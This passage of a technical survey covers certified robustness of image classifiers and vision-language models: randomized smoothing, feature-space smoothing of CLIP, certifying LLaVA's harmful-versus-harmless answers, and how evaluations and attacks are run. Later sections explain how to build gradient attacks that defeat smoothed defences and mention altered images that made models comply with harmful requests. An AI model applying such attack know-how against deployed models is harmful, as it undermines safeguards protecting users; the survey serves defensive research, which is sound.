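2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
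3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step measures the chosen class's probability on new copies because reusing the first set would make a class that came first by luck seem more probable than it is.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the class appears 99,000 times in 100,000. The lower bound on p is slightly below 0.99, and the certified radius is just under 1.15 instead of 1.16. Sampling costs little here, but it sets a firm limit on large radii. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p might still be slightly less than 1. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is

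0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

which gives a radius of about 1.9. More samples help very slowly. A thousand unanimous samples give 1.23, and a million give 2.17. No image can have a larger certificate at this σ with the same number of samples, even if f returns the same class for every possible input.

The 99.9% refers to the random draws, not the attacker. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing misleading noise and returning a false certificate. In a test on 10,000 images, up to ten false certificates would not be surprising.

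Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on the graphics card they used in 2019. The samples are independent, so several processors can share the work. Classifying an image without certifying it needs far fewer samples, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 samples.

With few samples, the system sometimes cannot determine which class is most probable, so it abstains. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions within the certified radius by moving the image to a point where the winning class has only slightly more than half of the probability. The ideal classifier g would still return the right label there, but a program that estimates g from samples would often abstain. This is a weakness for a system that must always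 give an answer, such as one that steers a vehicle.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Networks | Small, usually about seven layers | Up to 2 billion parameters, with special layers | Any classifier |
| Cost of a certificate | Two passes for intervals, up to ten minutes per image for branch and bound | One pass | About 100,000 passes |
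| Proof | Certain | Certain | Holds with a chosen probability, usually 99.9% |

The norm often determines which method is suitable. Intervals match an ℓ∞ budget exactly, because both let each value vary independently. Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it is equally strong in every direction. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists the radii for other combinations of noise and norm. For Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, as in the earlier conversion between norms. The radius of 1.16 from the example shrinks to about 5/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and to less than 1/255 on a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

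Higher resolution also helps smoothing. Cohen and colleagues note that a large photograph remains recognisable under more noise than a small one, so σ can be larger. Hong and colleagues vary the noise across the image, adding more where the classifier can tolerate it. This stretches the certified region in some directions, and its size in the narrowest direction depends on the pixel with the least noise.

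Smoothing also gives stronger certificates on ImageNet, at least in ℓ2. In 2019, it certified 37% of a sample of 500 images at a radius of 1, using a network of about 25 million parameters. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4%. Even at its smaller budget of 36/255, LipNeXt certifies only 41.2%, compared with the 49% that smoothing certified at the much larger radius of 0.5. However, LipNeXt's certificates are certain and take one pass through the network instead of 100,000, which makes them practical for a system that has to certify each image as it arrives. Cullen and colleagues also describe Lipschitz methods as faster but less flexible and often limited to smaller radii.

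Smoothing is the most practical of these methods for large pretrained models. Bound propagation cannot handle networks of that size, and a Lipschitz-bounded network needs special layers and training from scratch. Smoothing only requires running the model many times, although the model usually has to learn to handle noise. It works for both transformers and convolutional networks.

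## Can the features themselves be certified?

A feature certificate is a proof that the features of every permitted version of an image stay close to those of the original. For encoders such as CLIP, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, so the certificate has the form

for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, cos( φ̂(x + δ), φ(x) ) ≥ c.

Here φ is the original encoder, φ̂ is a protected version of it, and c is a number obtained from the proof. The proof does not use class labels, so it holds for every task that uses the encoder. Ordinary randomized smoothing cannot provide this guarantee because it counts votes for labels, and two noisy copies of an image almost never have exactly the same features.

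### Earlier routes

Instead of taking a vote, *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. To certify changes of length up to ε, it finds a radius R at which a ball around this centre contains slightly more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs (84% when ε = σ). By the argument behind ordinary smoothing, more than half of the outputs must remain in that ball after any such change, so the smallest ball for the altered input has radius at most R. That smallest ball also contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls overlap and their centres are at most 2R apart.

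Finding the smallest ball exactly is too slow in general, and the practical approximation weakens the guarantee to 3R. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine distance satisfies only in a relaxed form, so using cosine distance raises the factor from 3 to 10. Center smoothing suits many kinds of output, including a face detector's bounding boxes, but gives loose guarantees for the cosine similarity of features.

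A simpler approach is to average an image's features over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the image. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) applies this to classifiers that learn a new class from a handful of examples. Such a classifier averages the features of each class's examples to get a prototype, and gives an image the label of the nearest prototype. If every feature vector has length 1, the noise-averaged features are Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. The certified radius is the distance from the noise-averaged features to the decision boundary, divided by this constant. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) uses averaged features with a bounded Lipschitz constant to certify image search.

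For averaged features g, nearest prototype c₁ and second-nearest c₂, the distance to the boundary is

( ‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖² ) / ( 2‖c₂ − c₁‖ ).

Pautov and colleagues mistakenly square the norm in the denominator in both their formula and their algorithm. This overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart, and doubles it when they are 0.5 apart. If their code contains the same mistake, some of their certificates are invalid.

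### Feature-Space Smoothing

Xia and colleagues also average the features, but they get a tighter bound by measuring how steady the features are around each image. Their encoder scales every feature vector to length 1, and the smoothed encoder is

φ̂(x) = the average of φ(x + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The Gaussian robustness score measures how well the original encoder copes with this noise:

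S(x) = ½ ( 1 + the average of cos( φ(x + noise), φ(x) ) ).

The score is 1 if noise never changes the features, and ½ if their average similarity to the clean features is zero. The theorem states that for every ℓ2 change of length at most ε,

cos( φ̂(x + δ), φ(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ ) − 1.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.90 to the clean features, so that S is 0.95. Then Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.645. A change of length 0.25 subtracts 0.5, which leaves 1.145, and Φ(1.145) is 0.874. The similarity therefore stays above about 0.75. It stays above 0.5 up to the radius

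R = σ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) ) = 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674) ≈ 0.49.

The proof has four steps:

1. Keep the clean features φ(x) fixed and give every image u the score s(u) = ½(1 + cos(φ(u), φ(x))). This number lies between 0 and 1. A vote in ordinary smoothing is the special case in which it can only be 0 or 1.
2. Average this score over noise around the altered image. The worst case is the same as in ordinary smoothing, with a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so the average is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) after any permitted change.
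3. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the inner product, and the average of the inner products equals the inner product of the average. Doubling the averaged score and subtracting 1 therefore gives the inner product of φ̂(x + δ) and φ(x).
4. An average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1. Dividing the inner product by that length gives the cosine, and the division cannot lower the value unless it is negative.

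Because of the last condition, the proof holds only when the bound is zero or higher. Xia and colleagues also list some negative bounds, which the proof does not support, but such bounds would hardly be useful.

In the same example, the Lipschitz constant from Pautov and colleagues would guarantee a similarity of only 0.50, because it allows the averaged features to move by 0.40. A single constant has to cover the fastest possible change, and the features can change that fast only when the score is near ½, not at the example's 0.95.

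### The denoiser and the mapper

Encoders not trained on noisy images tend to have low scores, and retraining the encoder would require adjusting the language model to match. Xia and colleagues instead leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks, which they call the Gaussian Smoothness Booster.

The denoiser cleans the noisy image before it reaches the encoder, and is trained to restore both the original pixels and the original features. The mapper comes after the encoder and adds a correction to the features. It is trained to make them similar to the clean features, keep the mean and spread of each feature close to their usual values, and avoid any correction when there is no noise. The theorem still applies because it allows any processing between the noisy image and the features. The score now compares the output of the whole chain with the original encoder's clean features.

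At σ = 0.5, the two modules raised CLIP's average certified radius for a similarity of 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. A change of length 0.455, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each value by about 0.3 of a brightness step. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported 0.33 and 0.69 for the same encoder and noise level, so the radius seems to depend a good deal on the experimental set-up.

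### From features to labels and captions

A bound on similarity becomes a guarantee about a label if the features cannot reach a decision boundary without breaking the bound. Suppose the program picks the class or caption whose vector is most similar to the image's features. Let a_y and a_k be the clean image's similarities to the winner and to a rival, and let ρ be the similarity between the winner's and the rival's vectors. The point on the boundary nearest to the clean features then has a similarity to them of

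γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) ).

If the certified similarity exceeds γ for every rival, the winner cannot change. With the largest γ among the rivals, the certified radius is

R = σ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) ).

If an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two perpendicular class vectors, γ is about 0.82. With S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, its label is certified up to a radius of about 0.15. If the classes are instead two similar captions, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 to the image and 0.8 to each other, γ is 0.9989, and the image gets no certificate unless S exceeds 0.9994.

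For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a small layer with one prototype per class on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. They compared the result with ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5, using the same encoders and added modules. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are other encoders trained on images with text. The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| Encoder and method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
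| CLIP, Feature-Space Smoothing | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, ordinary smoothing | 86.8% | 79.0% | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP 2, Feature-Space Smoothing | 91.3% | 85.6% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP 2, ordinary smoothing | 91.3% | 86.2% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| EVA-CLIP, Feature-Space Smoothing | 86.4% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 57.3% |
| EVA-CLIP, ordinary smoothing | 86.4% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 54.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well, although ordinary smoothing is designed only to certify labels. Most of the gain comes from the denoiser. At a radius of 0.5, CLIP certified 37.0% of the images without the added modules, 42.9% with the mapper alone, 61.5% with the denoiser alone and 72.6% with both.

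CLIP's average radius is larger for labels (0.82) than for features (0.455). Xia and colleagues explain that features can drift a long way without crossing a boundary, but this cannot be the whole reason. Even when 50 prototypes lie as far apart as possible, an image that starts exactly on its own prototype can reach a boundary once its similarity to that prototype falls to 0.70, so keeping the label is a stricter requirement than keeping the similarity above 0.5. The trained layer probably helps too, because the label certificate applies to its output, and a layer trained to separate 50 classes can discard much of what the noise changes.

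On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with captions, the task was to find the right caption for each of 5,000 test images, with no trained layer. CLIP found it for 56.1% of the unaltered images. At σ = 0.25, smoothing certified 45.2% of images at radius 0, 10.8% at radius 0.25 and 9.3% at radius 0.5. SigLIP 2 did better, with 20.6% at radius 0.25. Many captions describe similar scenes, so the best wrong caption often lies very close to the right one and γ is close to 1, as in the example with two captions. More noise lowered CLIP's certified share at radius 0.25 to only 4.4% at σ = 0.5.

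### The missing confidence bound

Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and put this estimate directly into the formula. For the ordinary smoothing they compare against, they use a lower confidence bound, as the standard procedure requires. The comparison therefore slightly favours their method, and their published radii are estimates of the radii the theorem would give for the true value of S.

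The correction would be easy to make. Hoeffding's inequality, which both earlier methods use, guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the true score is at most 0.019 below the average of 10,000 samples. Subtracting this margin lowers an estimate of 0.95 to 0.931 and shrinks the radius for a similarity of 0.5 from 0.49 to 0.41. Sharper inequalities would reduce the radius less.

The effect on the caption results could be much larger, because those certificates need scores extremely close to 1. Even if all 10,000 copies had a perfect score, the true average could be as low as 0.9993 at this confidence level. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, such a score certifies a caption only if γ is below about 0.77. If two captions have a similarity of 0.5, the winner would then have to lead by at least 0.64. Few real captions can have such a lead, since Xia and colleagues report that most COCO images have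 small margins. A proper confidence bound would probably eliminate most of the 9.3%.

### Certificates from the shape of the feature space

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use no noise in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They fine-tune the FARE encoder so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Their classifier fits an ellipsoid to each cloud and scores an image by the distance of its features from the centre, relative to the cloud's width in each direction. It then adjusts the score for the cloud's size and how common the class is.

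This score is a quadratic function of the features, so a formula gives the distance within which the winner cannot change:

r = m / ( √(c² + λm) + c ).

Here m is the top class's lead over the runner-up, c limits how steeply that lead can fall at the image's position in feature space, and λ limits how much steeper the fall can become farther from that position. Dividing r, a distance in feature space, by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant gives a radius around the image itself.

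On CIFAR-10, the method's reported accuracy is 90.1% on unaltered images, and its certified accuracy is 78.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet, its reported certified accuracy is 45.7% at a radius of 1. A method that first cleans the image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, reached 67.0% but took 36 minutes per image, compared with under three for this method.

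These figures are not proofs, however, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the encoder's Lipschitz constant. They use CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and extrapolates to the steepest one. If the samples miss a steeper point, the radius is too large.

Their second theorem deals with features that are only approximately Gaussian. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the fitted one is κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 could therefore lower certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The bound applies to the average over all images and does not identify which images lose their protection. The formula for r holds for any distribution because it depends only on the scoring rule, so the real weakness is the Lipschitz constant.

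### Certifying the answer instead

Other methods certify the whole system rather than its features. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) deals with CLIP classifiers whose users write the class descriptions. Each new set of descriptions creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate, so certification has to be fast. A feature certificate avoids most of this work because the score S does not depend on the descriptions, so only the margin must be recomputed.

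*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each answer from a text-writing model to a yes-or-no question. The program adds noise to the image, leaves the text prompt unchanged and collects the model's answers. A second language model, the oracle, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The rest is ordinary two-class smoothing, including the confidence bound. The same approach works for a robot with a fixed list of commands, or for answers that the oracle groups by meaning.

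The oracle can make mistakes. If it mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate e, and labels a share q of the answers harmless, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

When q is above one half and e is below it, p is at least as large as q, so ignoring the errors is safe. But this result assumes that the two error rates are equal. Suppose only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones as harmless. It then labels 64% of all answers as harmless, and the procedure certifies the system as harmless even though most of its answers are harmful. Without any assumption about errors, the method proves only that the oracle's majority verdict will not change.

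Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 at σ = 0.5 on harmful requests from an earlier study, in which altered images had made models comply. The average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 roughly halved the radius, but certification took only 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. For at least one request, the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise, so there was no safe behaviour to certify. The smoothed system also returns a verdict instead of text, so it can serve as a filter but not as an assistant.

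### What stays unproved about free text

A feature certificate covers the features a language model receives, but not the text it generates from them. For classification and retrieval, the formula for γ extends the guarantee to the final decision, because that decision depends only on cosine similarities. A language model passes the features through many attention layers and picks one word or part of a word at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands. A proof would need a margin for every choice, and a single different choice changes the input to all later ones. Features with a guaranteed similarity of 0.75 could therefore still lead to a caption with a different meaning. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not cover open-ended text.

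The certificate also does not limit the length of the features, which LLaVA also depends on, and a bound on CLIP's summary vector does not cover the patch vectors. Even a similarity of 0.75 over all the patch vectors together would allow a quarter of them, if all have equal lengths, to turn through a right angle while the rest stayed the same, and those patches might show the object the user asked about.

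Finally, the theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise. To keep LLaVA fast, Xia and colleagues averaged only eight noisy copies, which raised the time per caption from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. Using 64 copies took about four seconds. An average of eight varies from run to run and may be far from the exact average. Their experiments with LLaVA under attack therefore measure robustness but do not certify the captions or the features that the language model received.

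## How are certified defences evaluated, and what do attacks on them show?

Researchers evaluate a certified defence by running a verifier and an attack on the same model. The verifier gives a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, and the attack gives an upper bound. Either bound can mislead on its own, because a weak verifier or attack can leave it far from the true value.

### Certified accuracy over a range of radii

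Researchers first measure accuracy on unaltered images, which shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. They then measure certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This share cannot increase as r grows. Verifiers that compute bounds need a fixed ε, so papers on them usually report certified accuracy at one or two standard budgets. Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks give each image its own radius, so one run over the test set produces a curve of certified accuracy against radius.

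In the January 2026 version of their paper, Xia and colleagues tabulate such curves by ℓ2 radius for ordinary randomized smoothing of a CLIP classifier. They used 500 test images from ten ImageNet classes and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 93.4% | 86.2% | 75.4% | – | – |
| σ = 0.5 | 91.2% | 84.4% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 49.2% |

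With 10,000 copies, no certificate at σ = 0.25 can exceed a radius of about 0.80, which is why the upper row stops. Less noise does slightly better at small radii and more noise at larger ones. However, the rows differ by only 8 to 11 images at radii up to 0.5, and this difference could be due to chance.

A table that lists the best result at each radius can mix several models. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the 67% accuracy on unaltered images came from a model with noise level σ = 0.25, and the 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 came from one with σ = 0.5. A user has to choose one noise level, and so cannot get both results.

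### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing reduce the certified accuracy curve to one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero, and it equals the area under the curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues titled their 2025 paper, which Jung and Szyller cite, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, and the arithmetic of smoothing supports that verdict.

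Very different models can have the same average certified radius. Suppose one model certifies half of the images at a radius of exactly 1 and none of the others, while another certifies every image at 0.5. Both average 0.5, but the first certifies half of the images at budgets of both 0.4 and 0.8, while the second certifies all of them at 0.4 and none at 0.8.

The average also rises more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. The smoothing radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that the base network gives the winning class on a noisy copy. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an already safe image adds 0.38 to its radius. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 on a difficult image can turn an error into a certified correct answer, but adds only 0.13.

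Even a useless classifier can have a very large average certified radius. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image as a cat is correct on 10% of the test set, and noise never changes its prediction. With 100,000 noise samples, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 10, the test-set average is 3.8, more than eight times the 0.455 that Jung and Szyller measured for a working smoothed classifier on the same benchmark. Certified accuracy at several radii would reveal the problem, because it would be 10% at every radius up to 38.

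### Time limits

Certified accuracy also depends on how much computation the verifier may use. Evaluators count an image as uncertified if branch and bound runs out of time. A longer time limit can therefore raise certified accuracy but never lower it. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they were measured with similar verifiers, time limits and processors.

In smoothing, the number of noisy copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Jung and Szyller used 10,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 but 1,000 in their main ImageNet evaluation, both at σ = 0.25. The smaller number alone lowers the largest possible radius from 0.80 to 0.62.

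### What an attack adds to a proof

A successful attack shows that an image the verifier could not certify is really vulnerable. It also avoids spending ten minutes trying to verify an image with a known adversarial example.

Jung and Szyller evaluated two certified CIFAR-10 classifiers, one using smoothing with σ = 0.25 and the other using CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. Attacks succeeded on 7.45% of the images the smoothed classifier got right and 14.80% of those the CROWN-IBP classifier got right. The approximate accuracies in the third column follow from these rates.

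| Classifier and budget | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ℓ2 change of 0.25 | 74.4% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| CROWN-IBP, ℓ∞ change of 8/255 | 35.9% | 30.6% | 25.8% |

The CROWN-IBP figure comes from only 20 steps of PGD, which would be poor evidence for an uncertified defence. The weakness of the attack matters less here because, given the certificate, even a perfect attack could lower accuracy by at most another five points. For the smoothed classifier, the remaining uncertainty is about three points.

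An attack can also test the certificates. If it changes the predicted label within a certified radius, either the evaluation or the certificate is wrong. Evaluators should first confirm that the change to the image lies within the radius, measured in the same norm and pixel units, and that they attacked the certified model. A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an image that fools only the base network does not disprove it. If the attack passes these checks, the cause may be a wrong formula, a programming error, rounding error or, for smoothing, an unlucky draw of noise.

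Failed attacks inside the certified radius are weaker evidence that the certificates are correct. Smoothing often certifies a radius much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, so a bug that doubled every radius could leave most certificates true, and even a perfect attack would find few errors. A more sensitive test is to run the certification code on a two-class linear classifier, where the smoothing radius equals the true distance, apart from a small allowance for sampling. An attack slightly beyond that distance should always succeed, and any success inside the radius points to a bug.

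### An uncertifiable teacher and its certified student

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can differ widely, as the two networks that De Palma compared show. One was an adversarially trained teacher, and the other was a student that learned to copy the teacher's features while also training for certification.

The student's aim is to keep its features close to the teacher's under any permitted change:

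minimise max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖h(x + δ) − hₜ(x)‖₂²,

where h gives the student's features and hₜ the teacher's. This has the same form as FARE's objective for CLIP. FARE estimates the maximum with an attack, which may miss the worst change. De Palma combines an attack with interval bounds, so that the student also learns features that a verifier can bound.

Suppose one of the teacher's features is 1.0. An attack moves the student's version to 1.2, for a squared error of 0.04. Interval bounds allow any value from 0.4 to 1.8, for a squared error of at most 0.64. The method moves both ends of the interval towards the attacked value. If the interval has a weight of 0.25, its ends become 1.0 and 1.35, and the largest squared error is about 0.12. The method sums such errors over all features. De Palma found that it works only if the teacher is robust to attacks.

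The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

The teacher's 1.2% means the verifier completed a proof for six of 500 images. For about 72% of the images, the attack failed and the verifier did not finish a proof, so the low figure reflects unfinished proofs rather than known weaknesses. At ten minutes each, these roughly 360 undecided images take 60 hours. The full test set of 10,000 would take about 50 days if the same share were undecided.

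The student's robust accuracy lies between 64.4% and 70.7%, while the teacher's could be anywhere between 1.2% and 73.3%. The teacher's is probably near the top of its range. When Croce and Hein re-tested ordinary adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, the networks' accuracy typically fell by three to six points, and the teacher's 73.3% was already measured with AutoAttack. A future attack would have to lower the teacher's accuracy by about nine more points to bring it below the student's guaranteed 64.4%.

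The same reversal occurs at 8/255, where the student has higher certified accuracy (35.8% against 0%) but the teacher has higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The student is 6.6 points less accurate on unaltered images at 2/255, but no future attack within the perturbation budget can lower its accuracy below the certified figure.

### Attacking a model through its noise

A smoothed classifier decides by a vote over noisy copies, which makes ordinary gradient attacks awkward. The number of votes for a class is a whole number, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves it unchanged, so its gradient is zero. Attackers therefore replace each vote with the probability that the base network gives to the correct class. They minimise the average over m noisy copies,

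(1/m) Σᵢ p_y( x + δ + noiseᵢ ),

or, equivalently, maximise the negative logarithm of this average. The gradient passes through every copy, and the same δ has to work on all of them.

A simpler option is to average the ordinary loss over the noisy copies, but maximising this average can favour a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. For example, consider two perturbations in a two-class problem with four noisy copies. The first leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.9 on three copies and 0.001 on the fourth, so the correct class wins the vote by three to one and the attack fails. The second leaves it with a probability of 0.4 on all four copies, so it loses every vote and the attack succeeds. The average cross-entropy loss is 1.81 for the first perturbation and 0.92 for the second, so an attack that maximises it would prefer the first. The negative logarithm of the average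 probability is 0.39 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so maximising that instead would favour the perturbation that succeeds.

Each step of the attack is more accurate when the gradient is averaged over more copies. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so averaging over eight still leaves about 35% of the error from using one. Jung and Szyller averaged over eight copies in each of 20 steps against their smoothed classifiers. That is 160 copies for the whole attack, compared with the 10,100 they used to certify one image, so an evaluator who wants a strong attack can use many more.

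Attackers should also draw new noise at every step, because a change tuned to one set of noisy copies may fail on others. The final test needs fresh noise too, with enough copies to show that the wrong label has a majority. Otherwise a close vote can produce a wrong label by luck, and repeated attempts will eventually find one. Evaluations also need a rule for abstentions. Jung and Szyller do not count them as successful attacks, which is sensible for checking a certificate but overstates the robustness of a system that has to give an answer.

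For smoothed features there is no vote to replace. The attacker can minimise the similarity between the averaged features and the clean ones directly:

cos( (1/m) Σᵢ φ( x + δ + noiseᵢ ), φ(x) ).

If the defence includes a denoiser or other added networks, the gradient has to pass through these as well. An attack that leaves out the noise is optimised for clean images, whereas the defence classifies noisy ones. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts each pixel value by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, while an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can shift it by at most 16. A pattern that works on the clean image may have little effect under so much noise.

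### Attacks on smoothed CLIP features

Xia and colleagues tested Feature-Space Smoothing, their certified defence for encoders, with attacks that push the averaged features away from the clean ones. At an ℓ2 budget of 8, CLIP's features kept a similarity of at least 0.5 on 79.8% of the images under PGD, but on only 5.4% under APGD. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the share of images with stable features by 74 percentage points.

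In Croce and Hein's tests on ordinary classifiers, automatic step sizes lowered average accuracy by only one or two points. Step sizes may matter more here because the objective is flat at the start, where the altered image has the same features as the original. APGD's first steps are twice as long as the budget, so it leaves this flat region immediately, while plain PGD with short steps may need much of its run to leave it.

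Neither result contradicts the certificates, because the attacks used a budget of 8, almost 18 times the average certified radius. With the denoiser and mapper, that radius was 0.455 for a similarity of 0.5 at σ = 0.5. The attacks show that the features lose their stability somewhere between the certified radius and 8, and tests at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 would help to locate that point.

Label accuracy stayed at about 86% even at an ℓ2 budget of 16, but the attack targeted the features, so it was a weak test of the labels. The certificates cover 72.6% of the labels at a radius of 0.5. Finding out how many of the rest are safe would require an attack on the averaged class scores.

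### Smoothed LLaVA under attack

Xia and colleagues also put their smoothed encoder into LLaVA and ran AttackVLM, M-Attack and FOA-Attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They used σ = 0.25 and averaged the features of eight noisy copies. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the share of successful targeted attacks in brackets. All six rows include smoothing, the denoiser and the mapper.

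| Task and encoder | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, original | 71% (4%) | 63% (3%) | 65% (6%) |
| Captions, FARE | 52% (7%) | 64% (10%) | 43% (14%) |
| Captions, TeCoA | 38% (14%) | 61% (17%) | 39% (10%) |
| Classification, original | 87.0% (0.2%) | 84.8% (0.2%) | 87.2% (0.2%) |
| Classification, FARE | 68.0% (1%) | 75.6% (5.2%) | 66.2% (1%) |
| Classification, TeCoA | 56.4% (0.4%) | 70.6% (0.6%) | 58.8% (0.8%) |

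(For classification under M-Attack, the paper's text gives 89.8% in one place, but its tables give 84.8%.)

Without smoothing, the original encoder kept at most 3% of its captions and 8.2% of its classifications under these attacks. OpenFlamingo improved similarly, with 57% to 61% of its captions correct. On the illustrated science questions, LLaVA answered 43% to 47% correctly with smoothing and 22% to 31% without it.

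Most of the improvement comes from smoothing itself. When Xia and colleagues removed both the denoiser and the mapper, classification accuracy was still 66.2% to 70.4% under the three attacks, and at most 1% of the targeted attacks succeeded.

Surprisingly, the original encoder does better than the adversarially trained ones once all three are smoothed. Much of the reason is that noise hurts the adversarially trained encoders more. Without any attack or smoothing, noise lowered LLaVA's classification accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4% with the original encoder, from 93.4% to 72.8% with FARE and from 88.2% to 59.2% with TeCoA. The denoiser and mapper were also trained for the original encoder, and Xia and colleagues used them on the other two without further training.

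The certificate covers none of these results. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 24.3, and strong attacks tend to use nearly all their budget. The average certified radius of the smoothed CLIP encoder at σ = 0.25 was 0.267, about a ninetieth of that maximum length. To stay within that radius, a change that shifted every pixel value equally would have to be smaller than a fifth of one brightness step, whereas the attacks could use 16 steps. No amount of sampling would close this gap. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies had perfect scores, a proper confidence bound would limit the radius to about 0.63.

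The eight noisy copies also only approximate the exact average in the theorem. Under M-Attack, the average similarity between clean and altered features rose from 0.450 with one copy to 0.562 with four, 0.590 with eight and 0.609 with 64. Eight copies are therefore nearly as good as 64 and a reasonable choice for a practical defence, but later attacks may still lower the measured robustness.

How much they could lower it depends on how the attacks handled the noise, which Xia and colleagues do not explain. The attacks had full access to the encoder, denoiser and mapper, and ran in their original best configurations. AttackVLM, M-Attack and FOA-Attack were designed for encoders without added noise. If the attacks did not average their gradients over the noise, they were much weaker than a white-box attack can be.

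Two comparisons suggest that stronger attacks exist. In the classification test, the smoothed features kept an average similarity of 0.59 to 0.61, whereas APGD had pushed CLIP's smoothed features below 0.5 on 99.4% of images with a smaller ℓ2 budget (16, against 24.3 here). This comparison is only suggestive, because the encoders, noise levels and objectives differ, and a targeted attack does not maximise how far the features move. The three attacks also scored within 2.4 points of one another on the smoothed original encoder, although they differed by about 30 points on FARE without smoothing, so the same obstacle may have limited all three.

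However, when Xia and colleagues doubled the budget to 32/255, FOA-Attack cut the smoothed model's classification accuracy from 87.2% to 35.2%, and the attack's targeted success rate rose from 0.2% to 24.2%. Smoothed FARE kept 48.4% accuracy at that budget, so the ranking of the encoders reversed. A convincing test at 16/255 would average gradients over many noisy copies of each image, attack LLaVA's answer as well as its features, and show that accuracy stops falling as the number of steps and copies grows.

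### The canary audit

All these evaluations use an ordinary test set, which may contain few of the inputs on which a defence is weakest. Jung and Szyller tried to create such inputs by planting specially chosen images, called canaries, in the training data and attacking them after training. The idea comes from audits of privacy-preserving training methods, in which researchers plant unusual records and test whether the trained model reveals them.

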